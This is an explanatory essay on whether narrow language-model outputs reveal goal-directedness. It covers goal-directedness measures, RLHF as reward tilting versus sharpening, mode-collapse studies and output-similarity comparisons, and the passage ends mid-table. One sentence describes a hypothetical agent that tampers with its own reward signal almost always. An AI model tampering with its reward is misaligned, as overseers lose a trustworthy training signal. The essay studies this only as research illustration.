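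Now suppose the mouse has four possible moves, two of which reach the cheese. One mouse always takes the same good move, while another picks between the two good moves at random. If we assume only that a mouse wants cheese, the best prediction gives each good move a probability of one half. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then −ln 2 = −0.69 for both mice, compared with −ln 4 = −1.39 for guessing, so both score ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. The first mouse has zero entropy, so its score could have been as high as 1.39 under the limit, but always taking the same one of two equally good moves adds no evidence that it wants the cheese.

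The same is true of favourite numbers. Suppose a model picks one of 50,000 tokens, of which 30 are the numbers from 1 to 30, and the candidate goal is to give the user any number in that range. A model that draws evenly from the 30 numbers scores ln 50,000 − ln 30 = 7.4 nats, and so does a model that always answers 17. Collapsing onto one number therefore doesn't change the score for this goal. The same would apply to text-davinci-002's preference for 97 if the goal were to give any number from 0 to 100.

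MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent tries to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to two, three and four, the best policy's score for the true reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. These scores are higher than those of the mice because they add up many decisions. Reaching a larger target is less impressive, though the score rose slightly between three squares and four.

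When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent kept heading for the nearest part of the region, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. By the same logic, a model that always says 17 scores higher for "wanting 17" than for wanting to give a number in range. The measure can mislead here, because low entropy counts as evidence again once the goal is allowed to be narrow enough to match the behaviour.

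### A goal for every fixed behaviour

Suppose we give the mouse that always goes right a utility of +1 for ending up on the right and −1 for ending up on the left. Always going right is now the only optimal policy, so the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum, although it scored zero for the cheese. A fixed habit of turning right would produce exactly the same moves, and MEG can't distinguish that habit from a goal because it compares the goal only with random guessing. MacDermott discusses work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues as the closest earlier work. Their method at least includes a rival explanation, since it estimates the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

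An old problem in decision theory is that every behaviour fits some goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the AI researcher Rohin Shah's statement of this problem with a creature that only twitches. The creature is doing very well if its utility function rewards each twitch.

McGregor and colleagues proved a related result that concerns entropy directly. They describe a system as pursuing a goal if its behaviour gives it the best chance of success in some imagined environment. They showed that a behaviour is the *only* best one for some such environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random mixture can't be the only best behaviour, because if it is best, then so are the deterministic behaviours it mixes. Conversely, any deterministic behaviour is the only best one in an environment where a single departure from it makes success impossible.

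Zero entropy is mathematically linked to having a goal, but the link holds for every deterministic system, including a calculator. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They add that they can't yet use their framework to tell which of the possible goals is a useful description, and that it will rarely help to explain a system's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does.

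MacDermott acknowledges the same weakness in MEG. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if we allow a rich enough set of utility functions, which may need to include functions of the situation as well as the action. The cheese-following mouse scores zero for any utility function of its position alone, since it ends up on each side half the time, but 0.69 for one that depends on both its position and the cheese's.

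For a language model, the equivalent is a utility function of the prompt and the reply. Suppose we treat the reply as a single choice and set the utility of each reply equal to the logarithm of its probability. At β = 1, the prediction then reproduces the model exactly, and the score reaches its limit of ln n − H. For a fixed number of options, the score therefore depends only on the model's entropy. Using Ansari's figures for a choice among 30 numbers, gemma-3-4b would go from 3.40 − 3.35 = 0.05 before tuning to 3.40 after it. This rise in measured goal-directedness equals the fall in entropy, so it adds no new information. MacDermott accordingly says that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output would not be very insightful.

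Another of MacDermott's results shows why text alone can't establish whether a model is trying to affect its user. Suppose a decision affects a later result only through an intermediate state, and knowing that state makes the decision irrelevant to the result. Then the goal-directedness score for the state is at least as high as the score for the result. An agent that is goal-directed about next week, for example, must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow. A chat model affects its user through its text, so its score for the prompt and text together is at least as high as its score for any effect on the user. A model that chose its words to please the user would score highly for its text, but so would a model with a rigid habit.

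### Choosing an outcome that could count

MacDermott avoids the trivial result by leaving the system's own actions out of the target. The target then has to be something in the world that the actions might change, such as whether the mouse has the cheese. An alternative is to penalise complicated utility functions, so that the penalty for a goal made to fit every action would outweigh the gain in predictive accuracy.

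The target must also be something the system can influence. MacDermott proves that MEG is zero if no decision affects anything that the utility function depends on. All policies then attain the same average utility, so the most random policy chooses evenly among the available actions, and assuming that the system pursues this utility predicts its actions no better than chance. For example, a chatbot's outputs can't show that it has a goal about tomorrow's weather, however narrow they are, because it can't affect the weather.

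Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that this zero is misleading. If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at getting it, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one doing its best. They note that zero is then also the maximum score, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. But MEG measures evidence, and zero seems right when no behaviour could have provided any. In their similar example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The score is again zero if the utility depends only on being swallowed.

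Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If these outcomes always occur together in the situations we have observed, MEG gives all three goals the same score. We can distinguish the goals only by creating situations where one outcome can occur without the others, for example by offering a hungry mouse some bread. For such reasons, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure.

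MEG can search over many utility functions for a chosen target, but someone has to choose the target and may not think of the right one. MacDermott warns that a system could be strongly directed towards something we didn't measure and still get a low score. How finely we describe the decisions and results can also affect the score.

MEG also doesn't separate wanting something from being able to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of earlier measures, including MEG, which Everitt helped to develop. Their alternative is

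(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

A mouse that sees correctly 80 per cent of the time, and always goes where it thinks it sees cheese, averages a utility of 0.6. This is the best it can do, and random movement averages zero, so Everitt and colleagues' measure gives it 0.6/0.6 = 1, or full goal-directedness. MEG gives the same mouse 0.19 if we know only where the cheese really was. It would give the full 0.69 if we recorded where the mouse thought the cheese was, but the equivalent information is hard to get for a language model. Everitt and colleagues instead estimate a model's abilities from separate, simpler tasks. Their measure requires someone to specify the goal, so it can't be used to find an unknown one.

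### Computation and changed conditions

For a known utility function, finding the best β is fairly easy in principle. The algorithm raises β when the system gets more utility than the predicted policy and lowers β when the system gets less, until it reaches the single best value. When the utility function is unknown and a neural network represents it, the search can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so the result is only a lower bound. In CliffWorld with one goal square, the search reached about 34, less than the 37.8 for the true reward.

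The algorithm also has to try out different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. MacDermott expects the calculation may be intractable for problems with many variables. The experiments used grids, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100 possible 100-token replies. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a further difficulty using two mice competing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. Game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem would arise with two chatbots responding to each other.

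Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to find a measure that is easier to compute. They trained a classifier to estimate how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from picking a policy at random. They tested it on 10,000 artificial environments with ten states and four actions, where the system could always choose to stay in its current state. Staying put was the most useful clue, and it was evidence against the policy having a goal. This is probably because a random policy stays put by accident in many states, while an optimised one does so only where staying earns enough reward. Settling into one state is therefore not a general sign of optimisation, though the result depends on which rewards and environments were sampled.

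The last limit is that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions in which we measured it. Kenton and colleagues' mouse on the ice is an example. Under the original conditions, the mouse with a fixed habit of turning right moves exactly like the one seeking the cheese, so both get the maximum MEG of 0.69 for the cheese. If we also include the changed ice, make the two kinds of ice equally common and let the mouse know which one it is on, the mouse with the habit makes the best move only half the time. Its score falls to zero, while the other mouse still scores 0.69. MacDermott suggests that interventions of this kind might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leaves that extension for later work.

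Knowing a system's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do under new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average result. We know its goal and have seen the effects of both treatments. Then some patients start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The researchers construct two sets of beliefs for the AI that fit everything observed so far. Under one set, the first treatment would succeed in 20 per cent of these patients and the second in 80 per cent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. The AI would choose a different treatment under each set, and we couldn't predict its choice however long we had watched it under the old conditions.

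## How training narrows outputs, with and without a reward

Behaviour under one set of conditions often isn't enough to identify a system's goal, so one might look for further evidence in how developers trained it. The 2022 argument went the other way, from outputs to training. Its fourth premise was that optimisation for outcomes best explains outputs as narrow as those of text-davinci-002. This is plausible only if other kinds of training rarely make outputs as narrow. In simple cases, we can work out exactly what each kind of training does.

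### Reward tilting and sharpening

Suppose a model chooses among a few possible answers to a prompt. Write b(i) for the base model's probability of answer i, r(i) for the reward that answer earns, and p(i) for its probability after tuning. With RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training maximises

J(p) = Σ p(i) r(i) − β Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/b(i))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the tuned model matches the base model and grows as they move apart. β is the price of moving, so a small β gives the reward more influence. (In the formula for MEG, β multiplied the utility, so a large β had that effect.)

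The best possible tuned model is

p*(i) = b(i) exp(r(i)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ b(j) exp(r(j)/β)

To see why, rearrange this formula into r(i) = β ln(p*(i)/b(i)) + β ln Z and put that into J. The base probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/p*(i))

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so p* is the unique best choice. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof for agents that act over many steps, where i is a whole sequence of steps. Reward training with a penalty is therefore a reward tilt, meaning that it multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

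Sharpening needs no outside reward. It raises each base probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

s(i) = b(i)^α / Σ b(j)^α

Suppose a base model gives answers A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. We can sharpen this distribution with α = 4, or train the model with β = 0.2 and a reward of 1 for D only. The reward multiplies D's probability by exp(5), or about 148, before rescaling.

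| Answer | Base model | Sharpened | Tilted by the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.114 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.887 |
| Entropy in nats | 1.14 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The two tuned models are about equally narrow. With α = 3.55 instead of 4, both would have an entropy of 0.47 nats. Their entropy alone could not show which one was trained with a reward, but their most likely answers are different. Sharpening can only strengthen the base model's most likely answer, whereas a reward can promote its least likely one.

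For a single choice like this one, sharpening is the same as Christiano's scaling of the logits, or lowering the temperature. For longer answers, the result depends on whether we sharpen each token or the whole text. Suppose a model replies "Yes" with probability 0.4, and otherwise starts with "It" and continues with one of ten equally likely endings, so that each of these longer replies has probability 0.06. Sharpening token by token with α = 4 makes "It" the first word 84 per cent of the time. Sharpening whole replies with the same α produces "Yes" 99.5 per cent of the time.

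So whole-text sharpening can change which word is most likely to come next, even without a reward. This weakens one of the objections to Christiano's explanation. Edited replies that return to the same ending at temperature 0 rule out scaling of the token scores, but not sharpening of whole texts. The preference for 97 is harder to explain this way, because the number was nearly the whole answer and davinci didn't favour it.

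### The same models trained both ways

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two objectives on three small instruction-tuned models, using the same reinforcement learning procedure and changing only what it optimised. In one version, a program gave a reward when the final answer to a maths problem was correct. In the sharpening version, the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the starting model assigned to the whole reply, so the procedure never checked whether an answer was right.

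The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. MATH-500 is a set of mixed maths problems, and AIME is a harder competition.

| Model and test | Before | Reward for correct answers | Sharpening, at the end | Sharpening, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 51.5 | 1.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 66.9 | 19.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 12.0 | 35.4 |

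Sharpening helped at first because the replies a model assigns high probability to are often correct. It then failed badly because every extra token lowers the probability of a reply. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token reply has a probability of 0.35 and a 200-token reply less than one in a billion. Training therefore shortened the replies until they contained too little reasoning to solve the problems. When the researchers removed the advantage of short replies by computing probabilities over a fixed length, Qwen2.5-3B still scored 60.0 per cent at the end of sharpening.

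The optimiser worked well in the failed runs. The sharpening score kept rising while accuracy fell, so the model was approaching an optimum at which it did badly at maths.

In this comparison, sharpening, which never checked an answer, also narrowed the model more than learning from correct answers did. The Qwen2.5-3B model that had learned from correct answers solved 66.9 per cent of MATH-500 problems with one attempt and 87.9 per cent at least once in sixteen attempts. The fully sharpened model improved only from 19.6 to 26.3 per cent, so it was probably making much the same attempt each time.

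Sharpening can do as well as reward training when the likely answers are right. Beam search, which searches for a highly probable reply without further training, scored 69.2 per cent on MATH-500 with the original Qwen2.5-3B, slightly more than the reward-trained version. Reward training does better on hard problems, where the most likely answer is more often wrong. On AIME 2024, beam search raised Qwen3-4B's score only from 29.5 to 30.0 per cent, while reward training raised it to 40.9.

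### Why a reward tends to leave one favourite

Conmy suggested that the penalty in RLHF might preserve variety, but whether it does depends on the penalty's strength, β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that training cannot collapse onto a few answers. But that probability can be tiny. With β = 0.1 in the four-answer example, D has a probability of 0.999, the other three answers share about 0.001, and the entropy is 0.008 nats.

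GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that common settings have an optimum with most of the probability in one place. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(i)/p*(j) = (b(i)/b(j)) × exp((r(i) − r(j))/β)

Small differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues mention 0.001 as a low value of β. At that value, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1.00 grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0.99. The better answer would appear almost every time, even though hardly anyone would notice the difference in quality.

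Equal rewards cause a separate problem. If A and D are both correct and earn 1, their rewards cancel and A stays ten times as likely as D, whatever the value of β. Lowering β only removes B and C. A checker that marks answers right or wrong gives every correct answer the same reward, so it leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the base model.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving extra reward to good answers to which the starting model assigns low probability, enough to offset the difference in probability. In the example, raising D's reward to 1 + 0.2 ln 10, or about 1.46, would give A and D each a probability of almost one half. The researchers reported more variety with no loss of quality when they tried this on language models and on models that design molecules.

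That analysis describes the best possible endpoint. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the path training takes towards it. ("Outcome" in their title means the final answer, not something the answer brings about.) In an idealised model with no penalty, they showed that

rate of change of ln(p(i)/p(j)) = p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j)

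where a(i) is the reward for answer i minus the model's current average reward. An answer's probability multiplies its own update, because training can reinforce only the answers that the model samples.

A and D each have a reward of 1, and the model starts with an average reward of 0.55, so a is 0.45 for both. But A's update is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, while D's is 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225. Under the equation, the ratio of A's probability to D's grows from 10 at the start to 37 when 91 per cent of the answers are correct, and to 91 when 98 per cent are, even though the two answers earn the same reward.

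Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable whatever the penalty, though they accept that a penalty opposes it and say it needs careful tuning. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because adding a penalty changes the objective, and the optimum under the penalty would hold A's lead at 10 to 1. The collapse also requires some wrong answers. If every answer earned the same reward, a would be zero throughout and nothing would change. Rewarding every random number equally would therefore not create a favourite through this mechanism, unless the effects of training on other prompts carried over.

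To fix this, they divide each reward by how often the answer appears, so that a rare good answer gets a larger reward each time. They tested this on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO, a common algorithm that reinforces answers that beat the average of a sampled group, ended up almost entirely in one region, even with a bonus for randomness. With the division, it covered all four.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes the collapse to the learning rule. Its example is an agent that can earn 10 by eating pizza or 100 by tampering with its own reward signal, and that already tampers 99 per cent of the time. Under the rule it proposes, reinforcement stops once the agent predicts rewards accurately, so the agent does not collapse onto tampering. The rewards are the same under both rules, so even in reinforcement learning the narrowness depends partly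 on how rewards change the network.

Narrowing can also continue until it lowers reward. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models on checkable problems using five recipes, two of which included a similar penalty. In each case accuracy rose for a while and then fell abruptly. They argue that training concentrated on one way of solving problems and made the others inaccessible, although a varied set of problems requires several. They also proved that no fixed penalty prevents this if the gap in reward is large enough compared with β. The models kept narrowing after it had stopped helping, which is hard to reconcile with the view that narrowing is a model's way of pursuing reward.

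### A reward for variety

Rewards can also make outputs more varied. Christiano attributed repeated numbers to rewards based on each reply separately. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) built a reward based on a group of replies. They asked a Qwen model maths questions without specifying a language for the solution. The model originally answered almost always in English, so they first trained it by imitation to use English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French about equally.

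Further training that rewarded only correct answers undid this balance. The model came to favour Chinese on one set of maths problems and Spanish on another. In a parallel experiment with five programming languages, it mostly went back to Python. Accuracy differs between languages, which may explain part of the drift. But Kulkarni and colleagues also note that a reward for correctness doesn't control which category the model comes to favour, so separate runs can favour different ones.

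In the simplest version of their method, the program samples 16 replies to a question and counts how many are in each language. In addition to any reward for being correct, each reply gets a language reward equal to the target share of its language minus the actual share. If the target is one fifth for each language, and 8 of the 16 replies are in Chinese and one is in Hindi, the language reward is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for each Chinese reply and 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14 for the Hindi reply.

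This worked well on the maths problems, where the five languages appeared almost equally often and entropy came very close to its maximum of 1.61 nats. Across the maths and programming tests, the models were 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ones trained only for correctness. The method could also get stuck if all 16 replies were in one language. They then earned the same score for variety, and because training compares replies within the group, it did nothing to bring back the missing languages.

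These models produce a wide spread of outputs because of a reward, so a wide spread doesn't rule out reward training. The models also don't need to aim at balance to produce it. While writing a reply, a model has no access to the other fifteen replies, so it can't choose Hindi to make up for a shortage. It can only learn to use each language with a certain probability.

### Narrowing by imitation

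Training a model to imitate text can also make it return to the same subjects. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. To someone who saw only the model's output, a story that kept returning to a lighthouse might look as purposeful as one that kept returning to a wedding.

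How much imitation narrows a model depends on what it copies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model, through imitation, preference training, and reinforcement learning. The version that learned from the answers of only two other models lost most of its variety during imitation. A version with more varied sources lost most during preference training. Reinforcement learning without a penalty restored a little of the variety that preference training had removed. On some tasks, nearly all the lost variety consisted of errors, while on others, most of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike.

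*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that the outputs of a model trained to imitate text can be narrower or more varied than that text, depending on the model and the data. This fits the theory, since a model that perfectly imitates varied examples should be varied too.

Some methods combine imitation with a check of correctness. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a correct solution to the problem, often one the student has produced, and the student learns to match the teacher's resulting token probabilities. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derived the optimum of this procedure. The optimum also reweights the starting model's replies, but by how much more likely each reply becomes after the teacher has seen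 the solution. A correct reply that resembles the usual solutions gains more than an equally correct one that takes an unusual approach.

They illustrated this with 100 possible actions, of which two separate groups of 25 earned a reward. GRPO with any penalty covered both groups. Self-distillation settled on whichever group the starting model slightly favoured, at every penalty strength. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model to find paths through graphs. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt, but further attempts solved few new problems. It failed completely on graphs with fewer open routes, which required having learned several approaches. The self-distilled model never received the reward directly, but it still became narrower than a model that did.

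### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far, a model's most likely output has been a fairly good clue to whether a reward narrowed its outputs, because sharpening keeps the base model's most likely output, while a reward can replace it. Human feedback makes this distinction less clear. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias.

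To measure it, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. People still tended to rate the answer that a base model found more probable as more helpful. The researchers wrote the reward as

r(i) = quality(i) + w ln b(i)

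and estimated the weight w at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(i) ∝ b(i)^(1 + w/β) × exp(quality(i)/β)

The power above b(i) is greater than 1 whenever w is positive, so the raters' taste sharpens the base model. Suppose all four answers in the table are equally good, w is 0.6 and β is 0.2. The power is then 1 + 0.6/0.2 = 4, and the result is exactly the sharpened column. (Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, so for long answers the estimated weight doesn't carry over directly.)

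Reward training can therefore produce the same probabilities as sharpening, including the same favourite output. A favourite that the base model already had is not evidence against a reward having shaped the outputs. RLHF may well reinforce such a favourite when the request is for a joke or a story, because many answers are equally good and raters choose the more familiar ones.

Trained models could often still produce varied outputs. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer, the models' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Like text-davinci-002 in the Python session, these models gave narrow outputs to one form of request and much less narrow outputs to another.

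### Reward training as Bayesian inference

The formula for the reward tilt can also be read as Bayesian updating, which makes reward training look less like making an agent. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing evidence. The factor exp(r(i)/β) serves as the evidence. In the four-answer example, the prior odds of D are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 148 gives odds of 7.8 to 1, which is the 89 per cent in the table.

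Their example is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. In this sense, training has updated the model's prediction of what text is likely to a prediction of what inoffensive text is likely.

We could get the same distribution without retraining by filtering the base model's drafts, keeping every D and keeping any other answer with probability exp(−5), or about 1 in 148. This filter discards about 94 per cent of the drafts, and 89 per cent of those it keeps are D. A user who saw only the final answers could not distinguish the filtered base model from the reward-trained one, even though the base model itself favours D no more than it did before.

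Korbak and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for understanding how developers tune language models. Maximising a reward with no penalty puts all the probability on the best-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Methods that train towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF. RLHF therefore seems to work because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises a reward.

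They expected the penalty to preserve variety, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues used the same formula to explain why variety is lost. Both are right for some values of β. With β = 1 in the example, D rises only from 5 to 12.5 per cent, which looks like a modest update on evidence. With β = 0.001, the "evidence" is so strong that the prior hardly matters.

Real training also departs from the formula. Mittal and colleagues note that many developers now leave out the penalty when they can check answers automatically. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula is still a reasonable but rough guide when training stops early and the model stays near its starting point. More importantly, it gives the probabilities of outputs but not how the network computes them.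 A network might behave like an updated predictor on every training prompt by computing which reply would score well.

### What a favourite reveals about its training

Low entropy is weak evidence of how a model was trained, since rewards, imitation and sharpening can all produce it. The model's most likely answer is more informative if we know the base model's probabilities. If it was already the base model's most likely answer, sharpening alone could explain it, though so could a reward from human raters. If the base model rarely gave that answer, as with 97, something other than sharpening must have made it more likely. That could have been a reward or training on a few thousand examples.

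Output probabilities cannot prove that a model was trained with a reward. Any tuned model that gives every answer some probability is the exact optimum for a reward of β ln(p(i)/b(i)) for each answer i. For the sharpened column with β = 0.2, rewards of 0 for A, −0.31 for B, −0.72 for C and −1.38 for D would work. This is the training counterpart of the result that every fixed behaviour fits some goal.

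Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim. Optimisation for outcomes is one explanation of narrow outputs, but in several of these experiments another kind of training narrowed them more.

Reward training reinforces whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, so knowing from the developers that they used a reward doesn't justify Premise 5's expectation that the model selects its outputs for their effects. If the mouse on the ice trains only under the original conditions, a habit of turning right earns as much reward as searching for cheese, and which one develops depends on what the network learns most easily.

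Training on an equal mix of both kinds of ice changes this, provided the mouse can tell them apart. A mouse that follows the habit then finds the cheese only 50 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the seeker, so a reward favours the mouse that adapts. Maths problems are similarly varied, since no single answer is right for all of them. Mittal and colleagues found gains on hard problems, which show that a reward can do more than strengthen a model's preference for its old answers. It is still uncertain whether such a model selects its steps because they lead to a correct result, or has learned many patterns that usually do.

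*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they judged texts. If the tuned models had been aiming at predictable text, we might expect them to choose it as judges too. This is only weak evidence against such a goal, because models may use different abilities to write and to judge.

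Outputs are most strikingly narrow on requests where a model gains nothing by varying its answer. When asked to pick a number, a model can get all the reward available in training by always replying 17, so a favourite number is among the behaviours least likely to show that a reward has taught the model to pursue an outcome.

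## What large comparisons of model outputs show

A model's favourite number is easy to measure because the answer is only a token or two long. Most replies run to sentences or pages, and researchers have compared such replies across dozens of models. How narrow a model's output looks depends on whether they count its next tokens, its whole answers or their meanings.

### Tokens, answers and meanings

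Gwern objected to Conmy's 2023 comparison, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, arguing that next-token entropy can stay high even when every story ends at a wedding party. Gwern compared this to a chess grandmaster who, against a mediocre opponent, may have many equally good moves that all lead to victory.

Variety of meaning and variety of wording add up. If each text has one meaning, then

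H(text) = H(meaning) + H(text | meaning)

where the last term is the entropy of the wording once we know the meaning. Suppose a base model gives a story one of eight endings and has four ways of telling each, all equally likely. A tuned model has one ending and 32 equally likely ways of telling it. Both have an entropy of ln 32, or 3.47 nats. For the base model, 2.08 nats of that comes from the endings. For the tuned model, all of it comes from the wording.

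A chess grandmaster has a goal even though their play has high entropy from move to move, so a search for signs of steering should examine where texts end up. But a model can also have a habit of ending stories in one way, so similar endings don't establish that it has a goal.

Later measurements support Gwern's suspicion. The 2024 paper *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and reported that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different perspectives. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured variety of wording and variety of meaning separately, using 16 stories for each prompt. The version of Olmo 3 tuned to reason before answering scored higher than the base version on variety of wording (0.80 compared with 0.23) but lower on variety of meaning (0.20 compared with 0.54).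 The base model's low wording score may partly reflect the sampling temperature of 0.6, since base models tend to repeat themselves at temperatures below 1.

The same experiment included versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without imitation or preference training. On average they kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning across 15 tasks, while the two fully tuned versions kept 38 and 34 per cent. The rewards were mostly for maths, code and following instructions, so they did little to favour any particular way of telling stories. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that narrow output is a sign of training on rewards.

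Studies that measure different kinds of variety can reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of tuning. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists several examples. In one, tuning made separate answers to a question more alike but put more perspectives into each answer. In another, preference-tuned models wrote code with less varied wording and structure but produced a greater variety of working programs, mainly because more of their programs worked. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that a given increase in token entropy is associated with nearly three times as large an increase in variety of meaning in tuned models as in base models. A tuned model can still be less varied overall if its token entropy is low.

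### The Artificial Hivemind

The largest study of meanings is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

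similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the study's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and a plot of the answers appeared to show only two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

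Jiang and colleagues also raised the temperature to 2. Janus's attempts at this had produced nonsense, but this test used min-p sampling, set to discard any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Even so, 81 per cent of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.7, and 61 per cent were above 0.8. However, the cut-off also removed sensible alternatives that fell below it.

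### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected new answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models and obtained the answers that Jiang's team had originally collected from 43 of the models.

The answers about time were very concentrated on one metaphor, with many rare alternatives, and did not form two clusters. The plot had reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, which captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in the new data. When a language model labelled what each answer compared time to, a river appeared in 80 per cent of the new answers and 90 per cent of the original ones. Weaving appeared in only 3 per cent of the original answers, and many other comparisons, such as a thief, a sculptor and a glacier, were also rare. Among new answers that used a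 single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.62 nats. Time was also a favourable example, because answers from the same model were more alike on it than on any of the eleven other topics tested.

A high average similarity can hide a minority of answers with different ideas. Suppose two answers with the same idea have a similarity of 0.85 and two with different ideas have a similarity of 0.70. If 80 per cent of answers share one idea, such as a river, and the rest each use a different one, then 64 per cent of pairs share an idea, and the average similarity is 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.70, or about 0.80. A model with an average around the 0.8 threshold could therefore be giving a new idea in one answer out of five.

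The other main problem is the comparison with answers to unrelated requests. A blurb for an invented religion will hardly resemble an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen, no matter who writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the *same* request that expressed different ideas. They used two separate methods to identify different ideas: clustering the embeddings and having a language model read the answers.

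| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, with min-p sampling | 81% | 61% |
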